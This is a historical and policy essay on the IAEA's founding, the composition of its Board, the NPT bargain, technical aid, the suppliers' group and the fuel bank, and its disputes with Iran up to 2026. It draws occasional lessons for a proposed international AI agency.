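The charge of colonialism is older than the IAEA. In March 1956, while twelve governments were drafting the agency's Statute in Washington, India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would bring about "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it, according to records quoted by VCDNP. India later took a lasting seat on the Board under a formula its delegation had proposed. An enlarged version of that formula still determines the Board's membership.

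### Eisenhower's proposal and the drafters

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. A UN commission had tried for six years to reach agreement on nuclear inspections and failed. Eisenhower suggested a more modest start, in which the nuclear powers would give some of their fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to the agency, which would share it out for peaceful use.

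In a 1954 speech to parliament, reprinted by the Indian news site ThePrint, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru agreed that there should be international control of atomic energy. He thought a UN agency sounded reasonable but asked what it would do in practice. He feared that part of the world would stay outside the system and "make all the mischief". He also disliked earlier plans for an atomic authority with an unlimited right of inspection, its own guards on foreign soil, and ownership of the mines and plants.

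The United States limited the drafting of the IAEA's statute to a small group of countries. It exchanged drafts with Britain in late 1954, and early in 1955 the two brought in France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, a little later, Portugal. All of the added countries except France were included because they produced uranium. Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal still ruled colonies in Africa, and Belgium's uranium came from one of them, the Congo. South Africa denied most of its people the vote. The group included no Asian or Latin American countries.

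In August 1955 the United States sent the draft to the 84 states that belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies, and 40 sent comments. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the drafting group in February 1956, so two of the twelve drafters were now developing countries. They wanted the agency to be more like other UN bodies, and one small result was that its "General Manager" became a "Director General".

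The group spent much of its time on the composition of the Board. The draft provided for 16 seats, with ten for the main contributors of nuclear material and technical help and six for members elected by the General Conference. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark foresaw "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt said that countries claiming to be superior in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium replied that there would be no agency without the uranium producers.

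India proposed dividing the world into eight regions. The five countries most advanced in nuclear technology would have seats, as would the most advanced country in each region without one of those five. India had fairly warned about domination, but this formula made India one of the dominant countries. The group settled on a Board of 23, with ten seats filled under the formula, three for uranium producers and a supplier of technical help, and ten filled by election. Nine of the twelve drafters could expect to sit on the Board permanently, and the other three every second year.

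### The 1956 conference and Bhabha's objection

The draft went to a conference of 86 states at UN headquarters in New York, which ran from 20 September to 26 October 1956. Any change to the text needed a two-thirds majority. Gerard Smith, an American official, welcomed this rule in his confidential *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (1956). The conference voted on some sixty amendments and adopted half of them, all with American support.

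The United States and the Soviet Union both refused any change to the draft's provisions on the Board. Liberia wanted to separate Africa from the Middle East, which the draft treated as one region, but lost the vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for the combined region to be guaranteed two elected seats. That request failed too. A South African delegate later recalled that the vote was tied.

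The sharpest dispute was about safeguards. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, objected that the draft made inspection a condition of aid. A country that got a reactor or uranium through the agency would have to accept inspection of what it received and of the plutonium the reactor produced. But a country with its own uranium and technology would need no aid and so would not be inspected, even if it was making bombs. He argued that the agency would therefore divide its members into two classes, with the weaker states subject to inspection and the great powers exempt.

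Plutonium was especially important to Bhabha because it can fuel reactors as well as bombs, and India's long-term plans for electricity relied on it. He told the conference that states had an "inalienable right" to produce and hold the fissile material their peaceful power programmes required, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *the world the way it was when the IAEA was born* (2006). Other developing countries also distrusted safeguards, which they saw as an attempt by the great powers to limit access to nuclear technology, according to the Arms Control Association's book review *Inspectors for Peace*. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that the Soviet Union took their side, partly because it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide.

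The conference made a concession to Bhabha on plutonium. The draft would have required a country to get the agency's permission for each use of plutonium from an agency project, and the conference removed this requirement from the final text. A country could keep what it needed for research and for reactors that it already had or was building, but it had to deposit the rest with the agency rather than stockpile it. Smith thought the agency had lost very little, apart from the power to reject a peaceful project because it disliked the design.

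India made concessions as well. It accepted control over uranium that a country supplied to an agency project itself, and over every later generation of fissile material the project produced. It called its acceptance "probationary" until East and West either agreed on disarmament or clearly were not going to. India also proposed that the agency give no help to countries with nuclear weapons programmes, but nobody took this up.

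None of this removed the two classes, so Bhabha's main objection still applied to the finished Statute. He also had a national interest in the matter, since India wanted as few restrictions as possible, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. That explains why suppliers wanted controls, but it doesn't answer his point that the controls left out countries that already had bombs.

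In 1956 the inequality affected few countries, because most could do without the agency. Smith expected America's friends to make their own agreements with Washington, the Soviet bloc to make theirs with Moscow, and India to need no outside help before long. The agency's controls would then cover only the few countries that wanted to stay independent of every nuclear supplier. The agency did not carry out its first safeguards inspection until 1962. Bhabha's objection became much more serious after 1968, when the NPT began to make inspection a general duty for states without nuclear weapons.

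### How a country gets a seat

Article VI of the IAEA Statute now fills the Board in three steps.

1. The outgoing Board designates the ten members that are "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that also counts the production of source materials, chiefly uranium.
2. It then checks the eight regions. In any region that has none of the ten, it designates the most advanced member. In practice these two steps produce 13 designated seats, each for one year.
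3. The General Conference elects 22 more members for two years, 20 of them from fixed regional quotas. Of the other two, one comes from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East, and one from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific.

An elected member cannot stand again for the next term, but the Board can designate the same country every year. The outgoing Board designates members, so countries with designated seats vote on whether to keep them. The United States acknowledged in 1969 that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members". The Statute does not define "most advanced". According to VCDNP, a group of experts in the 1990s came close to agreeing on criteria for it but could not agree on how to weight them.

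The table shows what this gives each region, using the distribution of designated seats from 1973 and adding China's, which dates from 1984.

| Region | Designated | Elected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Latin America | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Africa | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1 | 2 |
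| Far East | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shared between regions | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **All** | **13** | **22** | **35** |

North America and Western Europe have ten seats, or twelve with Japan and Australia. Countries of the Global South can hold up to 18 without counting China, which is a bare majority. They lose that majority when South Korea or New Zealand wins one of the elected seats in Asia and the Pacific. The Board decides most matters by a simple majority and the size of the budget by a two-thirds majority. On the first Board, in 1957, developing countries had only nine of the 23 seats, not counting Turkey.

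But their seats are mostly temporary, and more countries now compete for them. The agency had about 60 members for 23 seats in 1957, and 180 members for 35 seats in 2025. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that a country in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia waited more than nine years on average for its turn, compared with less than six elsewhere. A designated member never waits, so its diplomats can build experience of the Board's business that others lose each time their terms end.

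If an AI agency copied Article VI, fewer countries would probably compete for the seats given to the most advanced members. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The regional rule would therefore matter more. Brazil and South Africa, the only countries on their continents where the leading cloud companies rent out AI computing, would have a good claim to designated seats that they would not get under a simple ranking of the world's AI powers.

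### Enlarging the Board

African countries had trouble winning even the seats they thought the founders had promised them. Some drafters said there had been a gentlemen's agreement that one of the three elected seats open to any region would go to Africa and the Middle East. Morocco stood for one of these seats in 1957 and lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment to add two elected seats and guarantee three to Africa and the Middle East. At the same session, it again elected no African country.

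Britain suggested that two African states should attend the Board with every right except a vote. Some Board members called this "second-class membership", but nobody voted against the proposal. Ghana, under President Nkrumah, and Tunisia accepted in 1962. The amendment came into force the next year, and a Ghanaian ambassador has since chaired the Board.

The General Conference approved a second enlargement in 1970, by 54 votes to nine with 13 abstentions, and it came into force in 1973. It raised the Board to 34 seats, abolished the separate seats for uranium producers, and made Africa a region of its own. Developing countries now held 17 seats.

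Progress then nearly stopped. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members (23%) but only 15% of the Board's seats. The United States answered that technical advancement and financial contributions should count alongside geography, and Britain doubted that a larger Board would be efficient. Niger thought it absurd that regions with the main uranium producers lacked a proper voice. The argument lasted 22 years. During that time, in 1984, the Board unanimously and without discussion recommended an amendment to give China a designated seat.

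In 1999 the General Conference finally approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. It has still not come into force, according to VCDNP, because neither of its two conditions has been met:

- Two-thirds of all members must formally accept it. By 2025, 68 had done so and 120 were needed. Fewer than two countries a year accept it, and the target rises whenever the agency admits new members.
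- The Board and the General Conference must each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region. They have not yet adopted one. Arab governments would not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a general peace. Some governments regard even a draft as too sensitive to discuss, while others say that several lists exist.

The lack of an agreed list also affects countries that belong to no regional group and therefore cannot be elected. There were 17 such countries in 2023 and 12 in September 2026. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for more than thirty years to join a group. In 2025 it threatened to stand against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and the Far East group then admitted it.

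VCDNP concludes that, with some exceptions, developing countries have pressed to enlarge the Board and developed countries have resisted or slowed it. This fits the years before 1999 well, but even then developing countries were divided. Argentina voted against the 1961 amendment on Board seats because it feared for Latin America's share, and Chile made a similar complaint about a Spanish plan in 1985.

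The delay since 1999 is harder to blame on powerful countries. No country can veto an amendment to the Statute, and more than 110 members had not accepted this one by 2025. Many of them must be developing countries, because there are too few rich ones to account for the total. Most of the countries without a region have not accepted it either, and some members now think the amendment is out of date. Without a veto, the IAEA is more open to change than the hypothetical Compute Safety Organisation, in which any of ten states could block an amendment. But most governments must ratify an amendment to the Statute, so it can fail through indifference as easily as through opposition.

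An AI agency could avoid the problem with a formula that automatically adds board seats as members join, as Spain proposed for the IAEA in 1982. If its founders expect many countries to join later, as the IAEA's founders should have in 1956, they would do better to put the formula in the treaty than to promise an amendment.

### South Africa's seat

In 1957 the designated seat for Africa and the Middle East went to South Africa, whose government was building apartheid. South Africa mined uranium, which helped because the Statute counted the production of source materials as part of being advanced in atomic technology. Hecht (2006), in *Negotiating Global Nuclearities*, examines South Africa's part in the agency's early history and argues that technology and politics were separated only in rhetoric. For example, the seat nominally rewarded technical achievement, but it let a white minority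 government represent a region whose newly independent states were struggling to get elected.

South Africa kept the seat for twenty years. In 1977, under pressure from the developing countries and against Western opposition, the Board designated Egypt instead, even though South Africa had not fallen behind technically. South Africa still mined uranium and was secretly developing nuclear weapons. It later built six, then dismantled them.

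This was a real change, and it needed no amendment to the Statute. Because the Statute leaves "most advanced" undefined, a majority of the Board can decide who qualifies, and by then the developing countries had half the seats and needed only a few allies. But the change was limited. The developing countries replaced the holder of one seat, a government that was already isolated, and left the system of designated seats unchanged. The other countries that the 1956 formula assured of a permanent place still had one forty years later, so the case does not show that members could remove the United States or Russia.

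South Africa returned to the Board in 1995, after the end of apartheid. In October 2016 the Board elected South Africa's ambassador, Tebogo Seokolo, as chairperson, according to Engineering News' *South African new chairperson of world nuclear agency*. Designation once kept the seat from Africa's independent states, but it now assures a democratic African government of a place without an election.

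### The directors general and the two readings

The Board appoints the Director General for four years at a time. Westerners held the post for the agency's first forty years. The first was Sterling Cole, a former American congressman, followed by two Swedes, Sigvard Eklund from 1961 and Hans Blix from 1981. Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt took over in 1997, Yukiya Amano of Japan in 2009 and Rafael Grossi of Argentina in 2019. Of these six, ElBaradei and Grossi came from the Global South.

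Under the Statute, the agency should put competence first when it hires other staff. It should also recruit as widely as possible around the world, but consider how much each member contributes, which favours the countries that pay most.

ElBaradei's tenure is the best evidence that the agency is not simply an instrument of its main funders. In 2003 he told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, credit this independence to a secretariat that is well insulated from politics. In 2005 the Board gave him a third term, which Washington had at first opposed. The agency's independence allowed it to withhold its approval from the United States, but not to prevent the invasion of Iraq.

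Some historians see the agency mainly as a club of suppliers and former empires. *Turf Wars and Green Revolutions*, a chapter on its work in the developing world, argues that its non-political status was a fiction. The United States and other governments with large weapons programmes paid for much of that work, the agency exaggerated what atomic energy could do for health and farming, and its wide membership gave an illusion of consensus. The drafting of the Statute supports this view. The drafting countries, which included four colonial powers and South Africa, each got a regular place on the Board. The conference passed nothing that the United States opposed.

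On the other reading, newly independent countries joined an unequal body and gradually gained influence in it. They won half the seats on the Board, removed South Africa from it, and later provided chairs and directors general. The agency also offered them nuclear materials and know-how for peaceful use. In *Inspectors for Peace*, a history of the IAEA, Roehrlich (2022) describes this mission as a paradox, because spreading such materials and know-how can help more countries build the bombs the agency is meant to prevent. Countries that wanted only to protect their nuclear lead would have had little reason to take that risk.

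The first reading is more convincing for 1956 and the second for the period since the 1970s, although the leading nuclear powers have kept their permanent places throughout. Neither reading settles whether the agency is neo-colonial in Nkrumah's sense, because a Board can be badly unrepresentative and still have little control over anyone. Under the Statute alone, a country that asked for no nuclear help owed the agency its share of the budget and little else. How the Board's composition affects a country's independence therefore depends on what that country must accept from the agency and what it would lose by refusing.

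## What the nuclear bargain gave and denied developing countries

Most of what the IAEA requires of a developing country today comes from the NPT, which came into force in 1970, not from the agency's Statute. The treaty offered countries peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament if they renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards.

### The exchange

Three of the eleven articles in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), contain most of the bargain.

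- Article III requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It also forbids every party to supply such states with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for it, unless the material is under safeguards.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, the phrase Bhabha had used for India's claim in 1956. Parties must also help along the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with the needs of developing areas in mind.
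- Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

Article III, on safeguards, is much more exact than Articles IV and VI. It comes with inspectors and a deadline of 18 months for bringing a safeguards agreement into force, while Article IV, on sharing technology, sets no quantities or prices and Article VI, on disarmament, sets no date. Inspectors can catch a country that diverts uranium, but a government that shares little technology or keeps its warheads can usually claim to be complying. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though all five recognised weapon states still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them in the Global South, voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

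The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, because Article IX limits that status to countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in 1964, but India did not until 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

Changing any of this is very hard. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board at the time. The five therefore have a permanent veto, and other parties have one while they hold a Board seat.

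The other parties had real bargaining power once, in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended and a majority could extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely. They extended it indefinitely and received a stronger review process, a statement of disarmament principles, and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. South Africa, a democracy for barely a year, helped to arrange the deal. The Middle East zone still does not exist, and the parties can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

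### Who is inspected

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists three types of safeguards agreement. They differ mainly in how much access they give inspectors.

| Countries | Agreement | What inspectors may check |
|---|---|---|
| NPT members without nuclear weapons | Comprehensive | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
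| China, France, Russia, Britain, United States | Voluntary offer | Facilities that the agency picks from a list the government provides |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | Item-specific | Only the facilities and materials that the agreement covers |

Many countries in the first row have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at shorter notice. The agency introduced it in 1997, after missing a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Without the protocol, the agency can normally conclude only that the material a country has declared is in peaceful use, but with it the agency can eventually conclude that there is no undeclared material either. According to the EU, the agency had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states in its 2025 results and was still evaluating 63 others. The protocol is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt are among those that have refused it.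 Brazil's 2008 defence strategy made accepting any further restrictions conditional on the weapon states' progress in disarmament.

The IAEA does not have access to all nuclear facilities in the five weapon states, as Nuclear Engineering International notes. Defenders of this arrangement rightly say that checking whether a country with hundreds of bombs is secretly making another would be pointless. But inspections also cost money and expose commercial secrets. West Germany, Japan and Italy complained about these burdens in the 1960s, and the United States and Britain offered to open civilian plants to inspection largely to reassure them.

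The complaint came from rich countries because they had the nuclear plants. Most developing countries have little or nothing to inspect, so about a hundred states have a protocol that suspends most routine safeguards. Germany and Japan accept far more inspection than Ghana or Bolivia, and Germany accepts much more than China, which has nuclear weapons. The inequality under Article III is therefore between countries with and without nuclear weapons, which is a poor match for the division between North and South.

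### "Nuclear apartheid"

India never signed the treaty, and it tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

He asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India, and why India's nuclear weapons would be dangerous if the five were safer for having theirs. He also argued that the 1995 extension had made the five arsenals legitimate for ever, so India could no longer keep to its policy of preserving the option of a bomb without openly building one. His phrase "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" also took in the countries that a nuclear power protected. He wrote that Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australia all had such protection, and that only Africa and southern Asia were left outside.

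Some South Asians found this unconvincing. A critic in Himal Southasian mocked the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and pointed out that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The critic also thought India had been safer in 1998 than ten years earlier. Singh's argument for equal security would also entitle Pakistan to a bomb, and Pakistan tested its own within three weeks. It would entitle Bangladesh and Sri Lanka to one too, though Singh would have preferred that every country disarm. In his essay, Singh declared India a nuclear-weapon state, which kept the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states and moved India to the upper side.

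The main reply to Singh is that the treaty protects weak states most. Suppose two poor neighbours distrust each other. Each would want a bomb if the other had one, but both would prefer that neither did. With inspections, each knows that an outsider is counting the other's uranium, so neither has to guess what the other is doing or pay for an arms race it might lose. The treaty leaves the great powers as strong as before, but the neighbours would not have disarmed them by building their own bombs.

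Latin America's history supports this reply. Its governments agreed on a regional ban on nuclear weapons in 1967, a year before the NPT, and African governments signed one in 1996. Argentina and Brazil rejected the NPT for years as discriminatory, while each ran a nuclear programme that worried the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other, and they joined the NPT only afterwards, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. They evidently valued the inspections for their own sake.

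But the reply fails for a country whose rival is one of the five recognised nuclear states. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. If India had joined the NPT, it would have accepted limits that did not apply to China. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state, and was later invaded by Russia. Singh was right that the treaty offers such countries little, though "apartheid" is a poor name for a system India was free to stay out of.

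### What the aid amounts to

Article IV's promise of technology depends partly on trade between governments and companies, but its most visible form is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which is quite small. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) records spending of €137.3 million, or less than €1 million for each of the 151 countries and territories that received help. A large power reactor costs several billion euros, so twenty years of spending at that rate would not buy one.

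Only 5% of the money went to energy, compared with 30% to health and nutrition and 21% to food and agriculture. A little over half of all spending went on equipment and supplies, and most of the rest went on experts, training and meetings. Projects include radiotherapy for cancer, the use of isotopes to trace groundwater, and the sterile insect technique, in which technicians breed insect pests, sterilise the males with radiation and release them to mate with wild females, whose eggs then do not hatch. A country with no radiotherapy can gain more from one machine and the staff to run it than from a share in a reactor.

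Africa received €42.8 million, Asia and the Pacific €28.9 million, Latin America and the Caribbean €26.8 million, and Europe €17.1 million. Most of the rest went to projects spanning more than one region.

The programme relies mainly on a voluntary fund, while safeguards rely mainly on the regular budget, which members must pay into. For the voluntary fund, the IAEA sets a target and tells each member its share, but a member can pay less, or nothing. In 2024 the target was €96 million, and members paid 95% of it. Of the 177 members with a share, 111 paid in full, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The United States paid €23.7 million and China, the second-largest contributor, paid €13.9 million. Most of the members that paid nothing were poor, but New Zealand and Iceland also paid nothing, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo paid five times its share.

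The G-77, the developing countries' caucus at the agency, has complained about this for years. In June 2026 it welcomed members' payment of 99.6% of the 2025 target, but new resources for the programme as a whole had fallen, and the group said that funding was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable" (G-77, 2026). It regards technology transfer as the agency's main job.

Donors also earmark money for particular projects, which gives them more influence over who benefits. Malawi received €5.3 million in 2024, the most of any country, and almost €5 million of it was earmarked. Malawi, Kenya and Niger together received about two-thirds of the earmarked funds spent in Africa. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, received under €0.7 million for its national projects. Malawi may well have needed the money more, but a government that depends on earmarked funds has to request projects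 that donors are willing to fund.

The aid can also do little to narrow the gap in expertise. According to Envoy, many of the best scientists from poorer countries train in the North, and weak laboratories and limited careers at home make it hard for them to return. Their countries' access to the newest nuclear science then depends on the priorities of the states that already lead in it.

Technical cooperation is an odd reward for signing the NPT, because countries that did not sign get it too. Pakistan, which is not a party, received almost €1.3 million for national projects in 2024, more than twice as much as Bangladesh, which is. The programme began under the IAEA's Statute, years before the treaty, and any member of the agency can apply. It therefore shows that developing countries gain from the IAEA, but it is weak evidence of what they gained by giving up the bomb.

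This help also gives outsiders little control. A government that turned down a project would lose a cancer centre or a training course, which might be serious, but the rest of its economy would carry on. The G-77 insists that nuclear security must never be a condition of this help. It also objected when the Secretariat promoted a "holistic" approach that linked safety, security and safeguards in reactor design. In March 2026 the Board's chair recorded that the agency's safety and security reports no longer used the term, a small victory for the G-77 that donors would not have conceded if they ran everything.

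### The suppliers' club

Control is easier to see in the trade in nuclear equipment. After India's 1974 test, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would export and under what conditions. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. In 1992 its members agreed to supply major nuclear items to non-nuclear states only if those states had put all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

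The group now has 48 members. It has no founding treaty, decides by consensus, and applies its guidelines through each member's own export laws. More than 140 NPT parties are affected by its decisions but have no vote in it. Many developing countries see this as a breach of Article IV, because they accepted inspections in exchange for access and a private club then added conditions. Suppliers answer that Article III already forbids exports without safeguards, and that India had shown the danger of loose controls.

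The suppliers' group has become less Western as Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Mexico and China have joined. But membership depends on being able to supply, so countries that can only buy remain outside. They also have no real way to refuse the rules, because the rules bind the seller. The suppliers openly use sales to decide other governments' policy on nuclear weapons, which is the kind of power Nkrumah objected to, though most of their customers had already renounced such weapons by treaty.

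The group's hardest decision to defend was to exempt India itself, in September 2008, from the requirement for safeguards on all nuclear activities. The United States had urged the exemption. India had agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards, and continue its moratorium on tests, but it did not have to join the NPT or stop making bombs. It could now buy uranium and reactors abroad, as countries that had given up nuclear weapons could. Pakistan got no such exemption.

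India had a huge market, and Washington wanted it as a partner against China. The exemption weakens Singh's picture of a fixed caste system, because India, the largest member of the lower caste, negotiated a partial exit. The exemption gives little hope to Peru or Ghana, which kept the rules and had nothing comparable to offer.

### The fuel bank

In the 2000s suppliers tried to limit the spread of uranium enrichment as well. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so a country that makes its own reactor fuel has gone a long way towards being able to make a bomb. The NPT permits countries to make reactor fuel this way under safeguards.

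In 2003 ElBaradei, then Director General, suggested restricting enrichment to plants under multinational control. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a simpler and harsher rule, under which suppliers would refuse enrichment technology to any country that did not already have a working full-scale plant, and countries that renounced enrichment would get reliable fuel. Six governments, including the United States, Russia and France, proposed in 2006 to guarantee fuel for countries that chose not to enrich. Later that year the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel reserve owned by the IAEA if governments gave another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway had promised the money by 2009.

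A fuel reserve appealed to importing countries because suppliers had cut off buyers before. The United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station after India's 1974 nuclear test. Iran bought a stake in a French-led enrichment plant under the Shah but never received any enriched uranium from it.

Many developing countries nevertheless saw the plans as a suppliers' monopoly. Only about a dozen countries enriched uranium. If the rest gave it up, countries would be divided into permanent producers and permanent customers of nuclear fuel, as the NPT already divided them into states with and without bombs. The customers would depend on the producers to fuel their power plants, even though Article IV had promised them the right to make their own fuel. Some objectors also had an industry to protect. Brazil was starting to enrich commercially, and Argentina and South Africa had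 enriched before and wanted to keep the option.

In June 2009 they stopped the Board from moving ahead. That November the Board approved a smaller Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa were among those that voted against it.

The vote on the IAEA's own bank, on 3 December 2010, was 28 to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. The terms had changed in ways that answered most of the objections:

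- No country had to renounce anything. The resolution stated that members' rights, including the right to develop their own fuel production, would remain intact.
- Voluntary contributions would pay for the bank, so it would not take money from technical cooperation.
- The IAEA would own the uranium, and the Director General would release it under criteria fixed in advance. A buyer needed a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a clean record, had to be unable to get fuel commercially because of exceptional circumstances, and would pay the market price.

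Kazakhstan, which had no enrichment industry of its own, agreed to host the fuel bank. The bank opened at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen in 2017 and received 90 tonnes of enriched uranium in 2019, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. No country needed the bank in its first few years.

The developing countries had won the argument at the Board, and as a result the bank did little to discourage new enrichment plants. The suppliers then got part of what they wanted through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened its conditions for exporting enrichment technology in 2011. The countries that had resisted in Vienna as customers had no vote in that group. An AI agency that offered computing time only to members that gave up training large models would invite the same dispute, and if its leading members lost, they could likewise use their own export rules to get around the defeat.

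### Iran and the charge of bias

Iran has been a party to the NPT from the beginning, and it defends its enrichment as a right under Article IV. It hid parts of its programme until 2002. In 2015 it accepted strict limits in an agreement with six powers, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then enriched uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

In early June 2025 the IAEA's Board considered *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), an assessment of undeclared nuclear material that the Board had requested. Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that without Iran's help the agency could not give assurance that the programme was entirely peaceful. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China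 and Burkina Faso voted against. Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia and South Africa abstained, while Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco voted in favour. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined the attack and bombed nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then agreed on new procedures with it in Cairo that September. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the return of UN sanctions, a step that Russia (2026), speaking also for China and Iran, called void. After a second Board resolution on 20 November, Iran treated the Cairo agreement as terminated. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and all IAEA inspections there stopped until early June.

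Hopes rose that month when the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi was working out how his staff would return. Inspectors had still not reached the bombed sites by late November. The only inspections in the preceding quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency had last verified Iran's stock of about 440 kg of 60% uranium in June 2025. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency could not demand access to the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks (Rahman, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, 2026).

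Iran's ambassador, Najafi, made the charge of bias most fully in June. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer* (Najafi, 2026), he said that the agency had never reported the diversion of a single gram of nuclear material in Iran. He argued that the attackers had used the Board's resolutions as a pretext, and that certain members' funding gave them political influence over the agency. He added that Iran had 3% of the world's nuclear facilities but received 72% of the verification work in countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no Additional Protocol.

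The last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because only a few dozen countries belong to that group, most of them have little nuclear industry, and none of the others had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The lack of proven diversion is also weak evidence that none occurred when inspectors cannot see the material.

The agency answers the charge of double standards by saying that its rules on attacks apply to everyone. Grossi told the Board in June that an attack on any nuclear facility, "wherever it is located, is unacceptable", according to the IAEA (2026). In October he told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported. His legal case is good, since nothing in the NPT suspends safeguards when a country is attacked. But his general statement does not satisfy Iran, which wants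 the agency to condemn these particular attacks.

Iran's complaint is stronger against the system than against the inspectors. The United States opens only selected facilities to the IAEA, and Israel never joined the NPT. Both bombed safeguarded sites in Iran, which had joined, and neither has faced a penalty from the agency's Board. Iran also told the agency that it must keep information about the Iranian nuclear programme confidential after Washington offered rewards of up to $20 million for such information, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If an AI agency asked governments for the locations of their largest data centres, they would have reason to ask who else might see the list.

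### Nine nuclear-armed states

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea did, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union.

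The treaty does not account for all of this. Bombs are expensive, many countries that could have built them had American protection, and some faced no threat that justified the effort. But inspections helped. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, judged the safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and credited the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere it had found them except North Korea. They counted Iran as a success so far, but they wrote before the wars over that country.

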